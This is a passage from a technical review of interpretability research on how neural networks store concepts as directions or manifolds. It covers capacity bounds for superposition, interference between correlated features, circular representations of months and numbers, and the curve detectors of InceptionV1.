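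Choosing the subspaces carefully instead of randomly would reduce the average leakage only slightly. For m subspaces of b dimensions each in a d-dimensional space, the squared leakage averaged over all pairs cannot be lower than (mb − d) / (d(m − 1)). For 2,000 three-dimensional subspaces in 768 dimensions, this minimum is 0.0034, which is 13% below the random value. For single directions (b = 1), the formula is the square of the Welch–Rankin bound, which *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* uses as a lower limit on coherence.

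A manifold therefore picks up more interference than one direction, but it replaces many directions. Twelve perpendicular directions for the months would pick up six times as much total squared leakage as a flat circle. However, they would keep any two months 1.41 apart, while neighbouring months on the circle are only 0.52 apart. With 32 other concepts active, a decoder would confuse months about 0.3% of the time with separate directions and 20% on the circle.

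### Manifold capacity

Theoretical neuroscientists had worked out how many manifolds a linear classifier can separate before interpretability researchers took an interest in concept manifolds. In the theory of Chung and colleagues, a manifold is the set of responses to one object, such as a dog seen from every angle and distance. Each manifold gets a random plus or minus label, and the task is to find a flat boundary through the origin with all the plus manifolds on one side and all the minus manifolds on the other.

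Capacity is the largest number of manifolds per dimension for which this nearly always works. In a large population of neurons, the chance of success drops sharply from almost 1 to almost 0 as the number of manifolds passes this limit. *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) describes capacity as a measure of how much linearly decodable information about object identity each neuron carries.

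If each manifold is a single point, the capacity is 2 points per dimension. A classical counting formula gives the number of labellings of P points that a boundary in d dimensions can separate. At P = 2d, that number is exactly half of all 2ᴾ labellings. With d = 768, the limit is therefore about 1,536 points.

At the other extreme, each manifold is a cloud that extends without limit in D directions. The capacity follows in three steps:

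1. A boundary can keep a whole infinite cloud on one side only if it runs parallel to all D of the cloud's directions. P clouds in general position therefore take away PD of the dimensions in which the classifier could vary.
2. In the remaining d − PD dimensions, every cloud collapses to a point, so the result for points applies: P can be at most 2(d − PD).
3. Rearranging gives P(1 + 2D) = 2d, so the capacity is P/d = 2/(1 + 2D).

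For D = 3, the capacity is 2/7 (about 0.29) manifolds per dimension, which allows 219 clouds in 768 dimensions. Manifolds of finite size have a capacity between 2/7 and 2, because small ones behave like points and large ones like infinite clouds. The number of manifolds that a classifier can separate grows in proportion to d, even though each manifold contains infinitely many points.

Random labels put about half of the manifolds on each side. When the task is to pick out one object from many, only a small fraction f of the manifolds has the plus label. For points, capacity rises roughly as 1/(f |ln f|) as f shrinks. Chung and colleagues found that capacity rises this way for manifolds only if they are small enough. For large ones, it stays close to 1/D even if f is tiny.

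Cohen and colleagues applied the theory to AlexNet, an image classifier, using photographs from 50 object classes at a time. The effective dimension of the object manifolds fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last feature layer. Their effective radius, measured relative to the distance between manifold centres, fell from above 1.4 in the pixels to 0.8, and capacity rose. An untrained network with the same design showed very little change, so training caused most of it.

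We can't infer from these results how many concept manifolds a network can keep readable. The theory assumes that each input shows one object, so points from different manifolds never add together or interfere. The classifier is also meant to ignore where on a manifold an input lies. Shrinking every manifold to a point would raise capacity to its maximum of 2, but a network that did this to the months could no longer distinguish June from July. The limit of 219 also counts all the manifolds in the layer, whereas the earlier limit of 256 counts only those active on one input.

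### How many features can a layer hold?

Compressed sensing is closer to the readout problem. This branch of mathematics studies how to recover a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from fewer measurements. Here the list contains the strengths of m features, of which at most k are active, and the measurements are the d activations. Most of the results are about single directions.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, showed that the number of dimensions d needed to store m features, with at most k active at once, depends on how the network reads them. If it can run a nonlinear search for the simplest explanation of an activation, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough, a classical result. If each readout is a single dot product, about k² log m dimensions are enough, and Garg and colleagues proved that nearly as many are necessary. Adding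 a bias and an activation function such as a ReLU to the readout makes little difference. With either method, m can grow exponentially with d, so the more pressing limit is on how many features are active at once.

The k² comes from the worst case, in which a dot-product readout picks up overlaps of the same sign from all k active features. Each overlap then has to be below about ε/k to keep the total error below ε. Overlaps between random directions shrink as 1/√d, so making them k times smaller takes k² times as many dimensions.

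Garg and colleagues also point out that each feature only needs a readout vector that is nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions, so the directions themselves can overlap. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) overlap heavily, but the readout vectors (1, −1.33) and (0, 1.67) recover both features' strengths exactly. Both readout vectors have a length of 1.67, so they amplify noise by that factor.

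The worst case may be rare. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, requires the readout to work only for a set of active features chosen independently of the feature directions, which are random. Positive and negative overlaps then mostly cancel, and the total error grows as √k instead of k. If there is no other noise, it is enough that

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ),

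where δ is the permitted chance that any of the m readouts is off by ε or more.

For 32 active features out of 10,000, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 1%, the formula gives about 3,700 dimensions. For a million features it gives 4,900, which is about a third more dimensions for a hundred times as many features. If the same random directions had to work for every possible set of 32 of the 10,000 features, a calculation like Garg and colleagues' would require about 190,000 dimensions, far more than the 10,000 needed to give every feature its own dimension.

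In Vompa's simulations, a Gaussian approximation closely matched the actual failure rates when failures were rare. For the example with 10,000 features, the approximation gives about 3,100 dimensions, so the formula somewhat overestimates how many are needed.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* found a similar gap for a ReLU readout that only has to determine which features are active. The readout works for almost all sets of up to about d/log n features, where n is the total number stored, but if it has to work for every set, the limit is about √d, even with the best-spaced directions. Shi and colleagues observe that capacity bounds that seem to conflict often apply to different decoders, distributions of feature values or permitted errors. They also distinguish storing features from computing with them. For some families of logical tasks, a network that can compute every task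 needs more width than a layer that only stores the results.

The theory is less complete for subspaces. Engels and colleagues proved that the number of b-dimensional subspaces with little overlap still grows exponentially with d, but the exponent in their guarantee is smaller by a factor of b². Their proof sorts many nearly perpendicular directions into groups of b. Small overlaps between individual directions can add up to an overlap between groups that is about b times as large, so the individual overlaps must be b times smaller, which reduces the exponent by a factor of b².

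That guarantee may be well below the true maximum. Engels and colleagues' upper bound is far higher, and the proof allows for the worst possible alignment within each bundle, which is unlikely for random subspaces. If the guarantee were close to the maximum, networks would benefit greatly from keeping every concept in as few dimensions as possible. Engels and colleagues also note that the effect should be weaker in a real network, where many features may be one-dimensional.

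Under Vompa's formula, the case for manifolds looks weaker than a count of dimensions would suggest. A layer that stores 1,000 concepts with 150 values each, with 32 concepts active at a time, needs 150,000 directions if each value has its own, or 6,000 coordinates if each concept has a three-harmonic curve. But the number of stored features enters the formula only through a logarithm, and a contribution of length 1 causes the same average interference in either case. The curves therefore need only about 19% fewer dimensions for the same error per readout.

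The curves also tolerate less error, because neighbouring values on a curve are much closer together than nearly perpendicular directions are. The large reduction, from 150 dimensions to 6, applies only in comparison with exactly perpendicular directions. If the directions may overlap, a layer can store rarely active ones in fairly few dimensions, and the case for a curve depends more on its other advantages, such as sensible averages and easy shifts from one value to another.

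### Which features are active together

The calculations so far treat the set of active concepts as random. But in real text, weekdays often appear with months, and chess openings rarely appear with cake recipes.

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, propose a measure that takes this into account. For a pair of features, the effective interference is the product of three numbers:

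- the overlap between their directions
- the share of inputs on which both are active
- the average product of their strengths on those inputs

For instance, two features with an overlap of 0.9 that are never active together have an effective interference of zero. Two features with an overlap of 0.2 that are both active on 10% of inputs, with an average product of strengths of 1, have an effective interference of 0.02. They would have the same value if both were active on 1% of inputs with an average product of 10. Costa and Tolooshams therefore report the three factors as well as their product, to distinguish frequent weak interactions from rare strong ones.

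They tested the idea on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. In the most constrained design, an atom uses the same unit-length direction to read a feature and to write it back, with no bias. Its readout then includes its overlaps with all the other active atoms, and nothing else in the SAE can cancel them. Accurate readouts therefore require atoms that are active together to be nearly perpendicular, but atoms that are never active together don't need to be.

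The trained SAEs behaved accordingly. The constrained ones selectively reduced the overlap between atoms that were active together. SAEs with a bias, an adjustable gain or separate reading directions kept more of the positive overlaps, which lengthen the combined vector but don't necessarily improve anything. These results describe the dictionaries that SAEs learn, so they are only indirect evidence of how the language model arranges its own features.

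The measure covers single directions, and extending it to manifolds would take care. If two concepts with independent values lie on circles of the same size in the same plane, their average interaction is zero because positive and negative dot products cancel. Yet when both concepts are present, one can't tell from their sum which value belongs to which concept. Costa and Tolooshams also add up the positive and negative interactions separately, and both totals would be large in this example.

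If the two concepts never occurred together, they could share the plane without interference, as long as some other part of the activation showed which one was present. But an unusual input might eventually combine them. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas in July", which a network can process correctly only if it can read both concepts without relying on the other concepts that usually appear with them.

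## Does overlap between related features hurt or help?

"December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same text, so the presence of one is some evidence for the other. Capacity calculations that treat every overlap as noise don't account for this. If two features usually occur together, the contribution of one to the other's readout could be useful information instead of an error.

### Interference as a cost

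The toy models of Elhage and colleagues minimise interference between features, then filter out what remains with a ReLU and a negative bias. Over a wide range of sparsity, the trained networks arranged their features in pairs that point in opposite directions along one dimension. When one feature in a pair is active at strength 1, the other's readout is −1, which the ReLU turns into zero. The pair fails only when both features are active, because they cancel.

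In these models, a feature's own contribution to its readout is its strength times the squared length of its vector. Each stored feature therefore needs a vector of length about 1, so the squared lengths of all the vectors add up to roughly the number of stored features.

Most of these experiments used independent features, but Elhage and colleagues also tried pairs of features that were always active together. If there was room, the networks placed the two features at right angles. With less room, they placed them side by side, so that the overlap was positive. With even less, they merged each pair into one direction, which preserved the sum of the two features but lost the difference.

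### How overlap can carry signal

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, argue that positive overlap is much more important in realistic data than the toy models suggest. They study autoencoders, networks that squeeze their input through a smaller layer and then try to reproduce it. If feature i has strength fᵢ and vector wᵢ, its readout is

ReLU(|wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ),

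where the sum runs over all the other features and bᵢ is a bias. The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference.

Suppose a network represents the words "Hong" and "Kong" in one dimension, using the same vector of length 0.71 for both. When both words are present, each readout gets 0.5 from the word itself and 0.5 from interference by the other word, which add up to the correct value of 1. But in a text about King Kong, where only "Kong" appears, both readouts are 0.5, so the network can't distinguish "Kong" from "Hong".

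The overlap helps only because the vectors are short. If both had a length of 1, each readout would be 2 whenever the words occurred together. Costa and Tolooshams use "constructive" for any interaction that lengthens the combined vector, whereas Prieto and colleagues use it for interference that improves the reconstruction.

The months are an example with more features. Suppose the name of each month appears more or less often than its average depending on the time of year in a text, and the difference follows a cosine that peaks at the current month. Two numbers then determine all twelve features, and a network can place their vectors evenly around a circle, each with a squared length of 1/6. For a text set in December, the readout of "December" is exactly right, with 1/6 coming from December's own feature and 5/6 from the other months. June contributes as much as December because its feature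 value and its overlap with December are both negative, so their product is positive.

Data have low rank if a few numbers determine all the features. An autoencoder without a ReLU reconstructs its input best by projecting it onto the leading principal components, the directions along which the data vary most. If the rank is no higher than the number of hidden dimensions, d, the reconstruction is perfect. The interference on feature i must then equal (1 − |wᵢ|²) fᵢ, the part of fᵢ missing from the signal term. Because this interference is always proportional to the signal, it doesn't need to be filtered out.

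This solution also keeps the weights small. The squared lengths of the vectors in such a projection add up to d, however many features there are. For the months, the total is 2, compared with 12 if every month has a vector of length 1. Many networks are trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours the smaller total.

However, real data are only approximately low-rank. If a text mentions December and no other month, the circle raises the readout for "December" by 0.17 and the readouts for "November" and "January" by 0.14 each, so the network stores the season but mostly loses which month was mentioned. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove some of these false positives, so a network can combine both methods.

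### A test with twelve features

Prieto and colleagues first tested this on artificial data. For each sample, they picked a month, added a little noise, and switched on each of twelve features with a probability that depended on how close the feature was to that month. They then trained autoencoders with and without a ReLU, using up to twelve hidden dimensions.

The linear autoencoders always learned the leading principal components and kept the circular pattern. The ReLU autoencoders did the same with fewer than six dimensions, but switched to opposed pairs with six to ten. Twelve features need at least six dimensions to fit as opposed pairs, which probably explains why the switch happens there. With twelve dimensions, the circular pattern disappeared and each feature had its own perpendicular direction.

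In this experiment, the network arranged the months in a circle when it was severely short of space, and told them apart in another way when it had enough room. The circle was the least accurate of the three arrangements.

### Ten thousand words from Wikipedia

For a more realistic test, the researchers divided WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, into blocks of 20 lines or paragraphs. Each sample recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a block, but not their order or how often they appeared. The researchers then trained autoencoders with a ReLU on about 1.6 million of these samples. The advantage over studying a language model is that the features are known in advance, while their correlations still come from real text.

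With 200 hidden dimensions, the vectors of related words formed clusters, such as sports or proper names. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay, as the argument about squared lengths predicts.

The months formed a circle even in the raw data, before any training, because January appears with December and February more often than with August. An autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions had the same circle in its weights, with seasonal words near the months they occur with. As a result, "December" raises the readout of "Christmas". If a text mentions all twelve months, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel.

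"Beatles" is a clearer case of useful interference. When it was the only word in the input, its readout was close to zero. In 81% of the validation samples that contained it, the other words improved its reconstruction compared with the word alone, because band members' names and other related words raised the readout. This figure leaves out false positives, since it covers only samples that contain the word. Over all validation samples, the reconstruction still explained more than half of the variance in whether "Beatles" was present. The negative bias and the ReLU suppressed most false positives in texts that mentioned related words but not the band.

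The drawback is that the network recognises words less well in unusual surroundings. When "Christmas" appeared alone, its readout was only 0.2, so its readout is also weak when the other words in a text are unrelated to it.

Related words can also cluster without being stored accurately. Prieto and colleagues found meaningful clusters even when they looked only at words for which the reconstruction explained less than 30% of the variance. The network had encoded roughly what kind of word each one was, but not reliably whether it was present. Meaningful clusters are therefore not evidence that a layer can recover every concept in them.

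The main results also hold outside this dataset. Autoencoders trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, arranged the days of the week in a circle. A small transformer trained to list the words it had read so far developed topic clusters and a circle of months. That task is closer to what a language model does, but it still rewards recalling words instead of predicting the next one.

### Linear and non-linear superposition

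Prieto and colleagues say that a feature is in linear superposition if its direction overlaps with others and a linear decoder can still recover it accurately. It is in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear decoder can recover it accurately. Opposed pairs are an example of non-linear superposition because they depend on the ReLU.

This use of "superposition" is broader than that of Elhage and colleagues, who describe a linear autoencoder that learns principal components as having no superposition. The difference matters for capacity because a linear decoder can exactly recover at most d independently varying quantities from d dimensions. Linear superposition can represent more than d features only if some of them are predictable from the rest, as the twelve months are in the artificial example. It saves space by removing redundancy from the data and doesn't let a layer hold more independent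 information, which non-linear superposition can do if the features are sparse.

At a lenient accuracy threshold of 0.5, the Wikipedia autoencoder with 800 dimensions had the 522 most frequent words in linear superposition and 4,073 others in non-linear superposition. The remaining 5,405 words presumably fell below the threshold with both decoders.

These counts don't show how many words benefit from interference. A frequent word may have a dimension almost to itself, but the slightest overlap with another word puts it in the linear group. Conversely, "Beatles" needs a ReLU to avoid false positives but clearly benefits from its neighbours.

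In the autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions, a linear decoder recovered which of the twelve months were present with an R² of 0.98, meaning it explained 98% of the variance. The researchers took this as evidence that the months were in linear superposition. A linear decoder can't recover twelve words from a plane unless two numbers determine all twelve, and in real text they don't. So the month vectors must have spanned close to twelve dimensions, with the circle visible in only two of them.

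A plot of the first two principal components can show a clean circle even when the representation saves almost no dimensions. For example, suppose each month has a vector of length 1, with 90% of its squared length along a perpendicular direction of its own and the other 10% at its place on a shared circle. Neighbouring months then overlap by only 0.09, and a linear decoder can recover all twelve exactly. The plot still shows a perfect circle, because the circle is the only thing the months have in common, but the plotted plane contains just 27% of the variance.

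When Prieto and colleagues added dimensions to the Wikipedia autoencoder, the overlaps between months shrank towards zero and the circle disappeared. The Roman numerals from one to ten, which are rarer in the text, kept their order at sizes where the months had already become nearly perpendicular. A layer of a given size can therefore represent some groups of related words as a shared structure and others as separate features.

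### Shapes from word statistics

The circle of months can remain even when more dimensions are available. In the word-embedding theory of Karkada and colleagues, harmonics come from how often words occur near each other. The theory assumes enough dimensions to reproduce those statistics in full, and the months still form a loop.

The two results differ because the training tasks differ. The autoencoder has to reconstruct each word separately, so once it has enough dimensions, any overlap between January and February adds error. A word-embedding model is trained to make the dot product of two word vectors match how much more often the words occur together than by chance. January and February often occur together, so their vectors must overlap however many dimensions are available. Next-word prediction also rewards treating similar words similarly, so there is little reason to expect the month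 circle to vanish from a language model just because its layers get wider.

The loop comes from translation symmetry, in which only the time between two months matters, not where in the year they fall. Years and places have a similar symmetry. Karkada and colleagues compared the patterns for the 48 contiguous US states with a model based only on geographic distance and found good agreement in word embeddings, a text-embedding model and the language model Gemma 2 2B.

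The shape is distorted where the symmetry breaks. The curve of years in Wikipedia embeddings has kinks at the two world wars, which an unusually large number of articles discuss. The need to keep years distinguishable does not by itself explain kinks in those places. "May" lies off the circle of months because it is also a common verb. In Gemma, this distortion fades from layer to layer if the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, so the model uses context to correct its word statistics. The theory does not cover this correction.

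The months still form a circle after every co-occurrence between two months is deleted, as long as other seasonal words remain. With a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the deleted entries are only 144 of the 625 million in the co-occurrence table. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The circle therefore comes partly from how the rest of the vocabulary varies with the seasons.

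### Shapes from the task

Some circles appear even though the training data contain no correlations of this kind. To explain them, Prieto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of feature:

- A presence-coding feature indicates whether something is there, such as the word "June". A linear classifier can detect it. Different presence-coding features need no particular arrangement, so any structure among them has to come from elsewhere, such as correlations in the data.
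- A value-coding feature gives a number, such as a latitude or the cosine of an angle, which a linear readout can recover. Plotting two of them against each other can show a map or a circle, whether or not any features are in superposition.

The circles in networks trained on modular addition are value codes. This is the arithmetic of a clock, where 8 + 6 = 2, and the network in this experiment used a clock with 113 hours. If it represents each number by the sine and cosine of an angle, it can get the cosine of the sum from

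cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b,

and the answer wraps round automatically. Each pair of numbers appeared only once in the training and validation data together, so no two numbers were correlated. The network's circles must have come from the task.

A second network received pairs of cities from the 1,000 most populous in the United States and had to classify the direction from one to the other as one of eight compass directions. The easiest way to do this is to subtract the cities' coordinates. The network's representations of the cities contained a map. A linear readout fitted on some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98.

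The researchers then tested whether the networks relied on these value codes. They either kept only the value-coding subspace, replacing the rest (over 90% of the dimensions) with its average, or removed the value codes and kept everything else.

| Task | Intact network | Only value codes kept | Value codes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compass directions | 97.9% | 93.2% | 22.4% |
| Addition modulo 113 | 100% | 94.0% | 3.1% |

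Neither network needed most of its dimensions, so a shortage of space can't explain why they used a map or a circle. But the addition network was trained with strong weight decay, which may have favoured a compact solution even though there was room for a larger one.

Value codes don't fit easily with Olah's account of linearity, in which a longer vector means a more intense version of the same feature. Doubling a cosine of 0.4 gives 0.8, which is the cosine of a different angle. Prieto and colleagues regard this as a possible exception to the idea that features behave linearly. This is less of a problem if later layers use only the vector's angle, because its length can then still represent intensity.

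The researchers suggest telling the two kinds of structure apart by checking whether a shape matches the correlations in the data. This works for their small networks but not for months in a language model, where both explanations apply because month names are correlated in text and the model also has to calculate with them.

### What a circle reveals about packing

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes incidental interference, between unrelated features that share space because they rarely occur together, from structural interference, between features that share space because they are related. Its example of structural interference is a plane in which "rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle. But the toy models of Elhage and colleagues also produced triangles from independent, unrelated features. Since both kinds can produce the same shape, telling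 them apart requires knowing what the features mean or when they are active.

A model may also have a circle that it doesn't use in calculations that seem to require it. Engels and colleagues reported that two language models use their circles of days and months for modular addition. But in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by ordinary addition. It computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. The model has a circle of months, but the researchers couldn't find one where it adds the two numbers. The circles it uses there have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers.

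Even if a model represents concepts as points on a circle, it may not use the space between them. In principle, a ring of weekdays could also store the time of day, with Tuesday evening a little closer to Wednesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a clock time to the sentence moved the weekday by at most 6.3 degrees along the ring, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing the activation towards the next day had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. The ring behaved like seven separate states in a circular order, so the hundreds of values that a continuous circle could hold are weak evidence of how many this one holds.

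A plotted circle shows that a network's representations reflect the order of a cyclic concept. To show that the network packs the concept's values into two dimensions, researchers also have to remove the rest of the concept's representation and check that the network can still tell the values apart. Showing that many concepts are packed into one layer requires separate evidence that other concepts use the same dimensions and remain readable when they are active at the same time.

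## What do the curve detectors of an image classifier show?

InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, learned to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, such as dog breeds and kitchen utensils. Nobody trained it to find curves, but some of its neurons, called curve detectors, respond to them. Researchers have studied these neurons more closely than almost any others in an artificial network. A curve's orientation is a convenient test case for concept manifolds because it is a single angle, and researchers can draw a curve at any angle and record how every neuron responds.

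InceptionV1 applies the same set of neurons at every position in an image, so each copy of a curve detector responds to the patch around its position. The layer with the best-known curve detectors, mixed3b, has 480 neurons if all the copies of a neuron count as one.

### Ten neurons for one angle

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) traces how InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors from the line and edge detectors of earlier layers. In 2020 the same group had described ten curve detectors in the layer mixed3b. Each responds most to curves of one orientation and gradually less as the curve turns away from it. Together they cover 360 degrees, apart from a few gaps. For straight lines, 180 degrees would be enough, because a line looks the same after half a turn, but a curve bulges to one side, so half a turn changes an arch into a bowl.

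Two tests indicate that the curve neurons detect curves rather than objects that contain them, such as the clocks in many of the photographs that most excite neuron 379. When the group generated images from scratch to excite the curve neurons as much as possible, they got curves every time, even when they rewarded the procedure for variety. One of the researchers also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly neuron 379 had responded to them. The neuron responded strongly to clear curves and was most inhibited by curves facing another way. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of its average output, and many of the other images contained faint curves that the researcher had missed.

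For more control, the researchers also tested simple drawn curves, varying their orientation and radius. The most effective drawings raised a neuron's activity up to 24 standard deviations above its average. Colour made little difference. Corners made of two straight lines excited the neurons less than curves did, and the response grew as the researchers rounded the corners off. However, barely visible changes in orientation or radius sometimes shifted the response by several standard deviations, so the neurons' tuning curves are less smooth than those of an ideal manifold.

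The group also rotated natural images and recorded all the curve neurons at once. Each neuron's response formed a single bump around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron stopped responding, a neighbour started. Neuron 379 stops responding when a curve is about 45 degrees from its preferred orientation, and it is active at only 11% of image positions.

In *Curve Circuits*, the researchers then used what they had learned from InceptionV1's weights to build a small network by hand. Its curve neurons responded much like InceptionV1's across a range of radii and orientations, which is good evidence that the researchers understood how InceptionV1 detects curves. But they designed the copy to have the same kind of neurons, so it doesn't show whether a network needs ten of them.

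### Why not two neurons?

An angle can be stored as two numbers, its cosine and its sine. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Chris Olah and Josh Batson asked why InceptionV1 uses about ten neurons to represent a curve's orientation when two might be enough.

Part of the answer is that InceptionV1 passes every neuron's output through a ReLU, so no activation can be negative, whereas a sine and a cosine are each negative half the time. Adding 1 to both would fix this, but the neurons also have to show how strong the curve is. For a curve at angle θ with strength m, the two activations would be

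m(1 + cos θ) and m(1 + sin θ).

At strength 1, a curve at 45 degrees gives (1.71, 1.71) and a curve at 225 degrees gives (0.29, 0.29). A curve at 45 degrees with about a sixth of that strength would also give (0.29, 0.29), so the network couldn't tell it from a strength-1 curve facing the opposite way.

Other tuning curves for the two neurons would have the same problem. If strength scales the vector, each orientation needs its own direction, but vectors with two non-negative coordinates cover only a quarter turn of directions. A full circle of orientations can't be mapped continuously into a quarter turn without giving two orientations the same direction. Two neurons could avoid this by resting at a positive activation when there is no curve and moving up or down from it, but the real curve neurons are inactive at most positions.

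Three neurons are enough to represent a curve's strength m and angle θ. If their activations are m(1 + cos θ), m(1 + cos(θ − 120°)) and m(1 + cos(θ − 240°)), their sum, 3m, gives the strength, and the differences between them give the angle. This raises the question of why the network uses ten neurons.

The most likely reason is that narrow tuning curves are easier for the next layer to use. Each neuron in that layer first computes a weighted sum of the activations it receives. With the three broad neurons, this sum is always a constant plus one cosine wave, which has a single peak, so no choice of weights makes a neuron respond to two separate orientations but not to those between them. Some later neurons do respond this way. One neuron in the next layer responds to upward-facing curves and to curves at two other angles, apparently because it detects the tops of cups and pans seen from the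 side.

With ten narrow neurons, the next layer can have a separate weight for each range of orientations. Suppose the neurons' preferred orientations are 36 degrees apart, and each neuron responds within 45 degrees of its preferred orientation, with an activation that follows the top half of a cosine wave. A curve at 10 degrees produces activations of 0.94 in the neuron for 0 degrees, 0.62 in the neuron for 36 degrees, and 0 in the other eight. At half the strength, the first two activations fall to 0.47 and 0.31 but keep the same ratio, so the ratio gives the orientation and the size gives the strength.

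Narrowly tuned neurons also represent two curves separately. Two curves at right angles excite largely separate neurons, whereas in a code with one sine and one cosine they would look like a single curve halfway between them. The network could compute narrow responses from three broadly tuned neurons, but it would need an additional layer of about ten neurons.

### A toy model of features on a circle

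Olah and Batson wanted to know whether a network would divide a continuous concept into separate units by itself. They used the set-up of Elhage and colleagues' toy models, with a ReLU at the output, but placed many features at equal intervals around a circle instead of making them independent. Neighbouring features therefore responded to similar data.

For each data point, they picked a random angle θ and a random strength m. The feature at angle φ then had the value

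m cos((φ − θ)/ℓ) if |φ − θ| ≤ ℓπ/2, and 0 otherwise.

The length scale ℓ sets how finely the network has to distinguish positions on the circle. A feature is active for angles within 90 degrees of its own when ℓ is 1, and within 45 degrees when ℓ is 0.5, as for neuron 379.

The length scale determines how many dimensions the network needs. Two are enough for ℓ = 1. The network can store the point (m cos θ, m sin θ) and read out the feature at φ with a dot product, which gives m cos(φ − θ). The ReLU sets the negative half of this wave to zero, and the result is exact at every strength.

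For ℓ = 0.5, the readout from two dimensions is too wide. To narrow it to 45 degrees on each side, the network can multiply the readout by 3.41 and subtract 2.41, which gives the correct peak of 1 for a curve of strength 1. However, a fixed subtraction works for only one strength, so a curve of strength 0.7 produces no response and a curve of strength 2 produces 4.4.

Higher harmonics avoid this problem. The similarity on the three-harmonic curve from the earlier section falls to zero at exactly 45 degrees without any subtraction, so the width is the same at every strength. The ReLU removes the negative values beyond 45 degrees and leaves only a rebound of about 2% of the peak. Using more than two dimensions can therefore help a network produce narrow responses at many strengths, even though the concept is a single angle.

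When Olah and Batson trained their networks, the continuous circle of features broke up into discrete units, an effect they called "emergent discretization". They suggested that these units might be what researchers mean by features. They also described the results as extremely preliminary and warned that the discretization at the smallest length scale might be an optimisation failure, in which training got stuck in a poor solution. If so, the units would be weak evidence about the best way to represent a circle.

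The toy model also doesn't explain why discrete units would be individual neurons. Only its output has a ReLU, so rotating the compressed representation together with the weights that read it would not change the output. The units are directions in that space, and nothing makes them line up with single neurons. In mixed3b the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which would favor aligning narrow responses with neurons, but the experiment did not test this.

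### What sparse autoencoders found in the gaps

The ten neurons do not cover all orientations equally well. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for the missing orientations. Mixed3b has several branches with different filter sizes, and most of its curve detectors are in the 5×5 branch. Gorton trained an SAE on this branch, using eight times as many atoms as the branch has neurons, then tested the atoms on the same kind of drawn curves. Some atoms closely matched the known neurons. Others responded to orientations that no single neuron responded to.

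These atoms show that the missing orientations produce recognisable patterns across several neurons, but not that the network has a separate unit for each orientation, because SAEs divide up a circle even when it has no units. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a plain circle in two dimensions. Four atoms are enough to rebuild every point, but the SAEs kept reducing their loss by using dozens, each active on a shorter arc.

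The reason is the penalty that keeps SAEs sparse, which in this experiment was proportional to the sum of the atoms' activations. Suppose an SAE has to rebuild a point on a circle of radius 1, midway between two atoms. With four evenly spaced atoms, the two activations add up to 1.41. With eight atoms, the total falls to 1.08, and with 24 it is 1.01. So adding atoms lowers the penalty for rebuilding the same circle.

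SAEs may not divide up every manifold. When Michaud and colleagues let the points vary in length as well as direction, the SAEs stopped doing so and the loss levelled off early. Curves in images also vary in strength, so it is unclear how many of Gorton's atoms come from the network and how many from the SAE's penalty.

The narrow tuning of the ten curve neurons is a property of the network rather than a product of the SAE, because the 2020 study measured the neurons directly. It therefore needs an explanation of the kind given above. *Structuring Sparsity* argues that the tiling of orientations in InceptionV1 is what one would expect when a method looks for single directions in a network that stores manifolds. This could explain the SAE atoms, but not the tuning of the neurons.

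Gorton also examined neuron 359, a "double curve" detector that responds to two very different orientations. Earlier researchers had suspected that it was in superposition. The SAE split it mainly into three atoms, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third atom was an SAE error, so she trained two more SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the double-curve atom grew weaker and the single-curve atoms grew stronger.

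Neuron 359 may provide another coordinate of the same manifold rather than serve two unrelated functions, as this reading implies, because both functions concern the orientation of a curve. A tuning curve with two peaks is ambiguous by itself, but the other neurons can resolve the ambiguity. Double-curve neurons also respond to some of the orientations that the ten ordinary detectors miss. The SAE result doesn't rule out the manifold interpretation, because an SAE must describe the neuron using separate directions either way.

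### Ripples and harmonics

If the network needs to distinguish nearby orientations well, the ring of curve responses should bend through more than two dimensions. In a July 2024 Anthropic research update, Olah wrote that a manifold may have a more complicated shape than its topology suggests, because making nearby points easier to tell apart may help the model. He warned that if the first few principal components show a clean shape, the remaining ones may look like noise but be essential to the geometry. Gurnee and colleagues report that Olah predicted ripples in such manifolds and that Gorton then observed them in InceptionV1's curve features.

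*Structuring Sparsity* measured the ripples in 2026 with a block-sparse featurizer (BSF), which resembles an SAE but uses small subspaces, called blocks, instead of single directions. Each block had 16 dimensions, far more than a circle needs. A single block stayed active for curves of every orientation, whereas each neuron or SAE atom responded to only some orientations.

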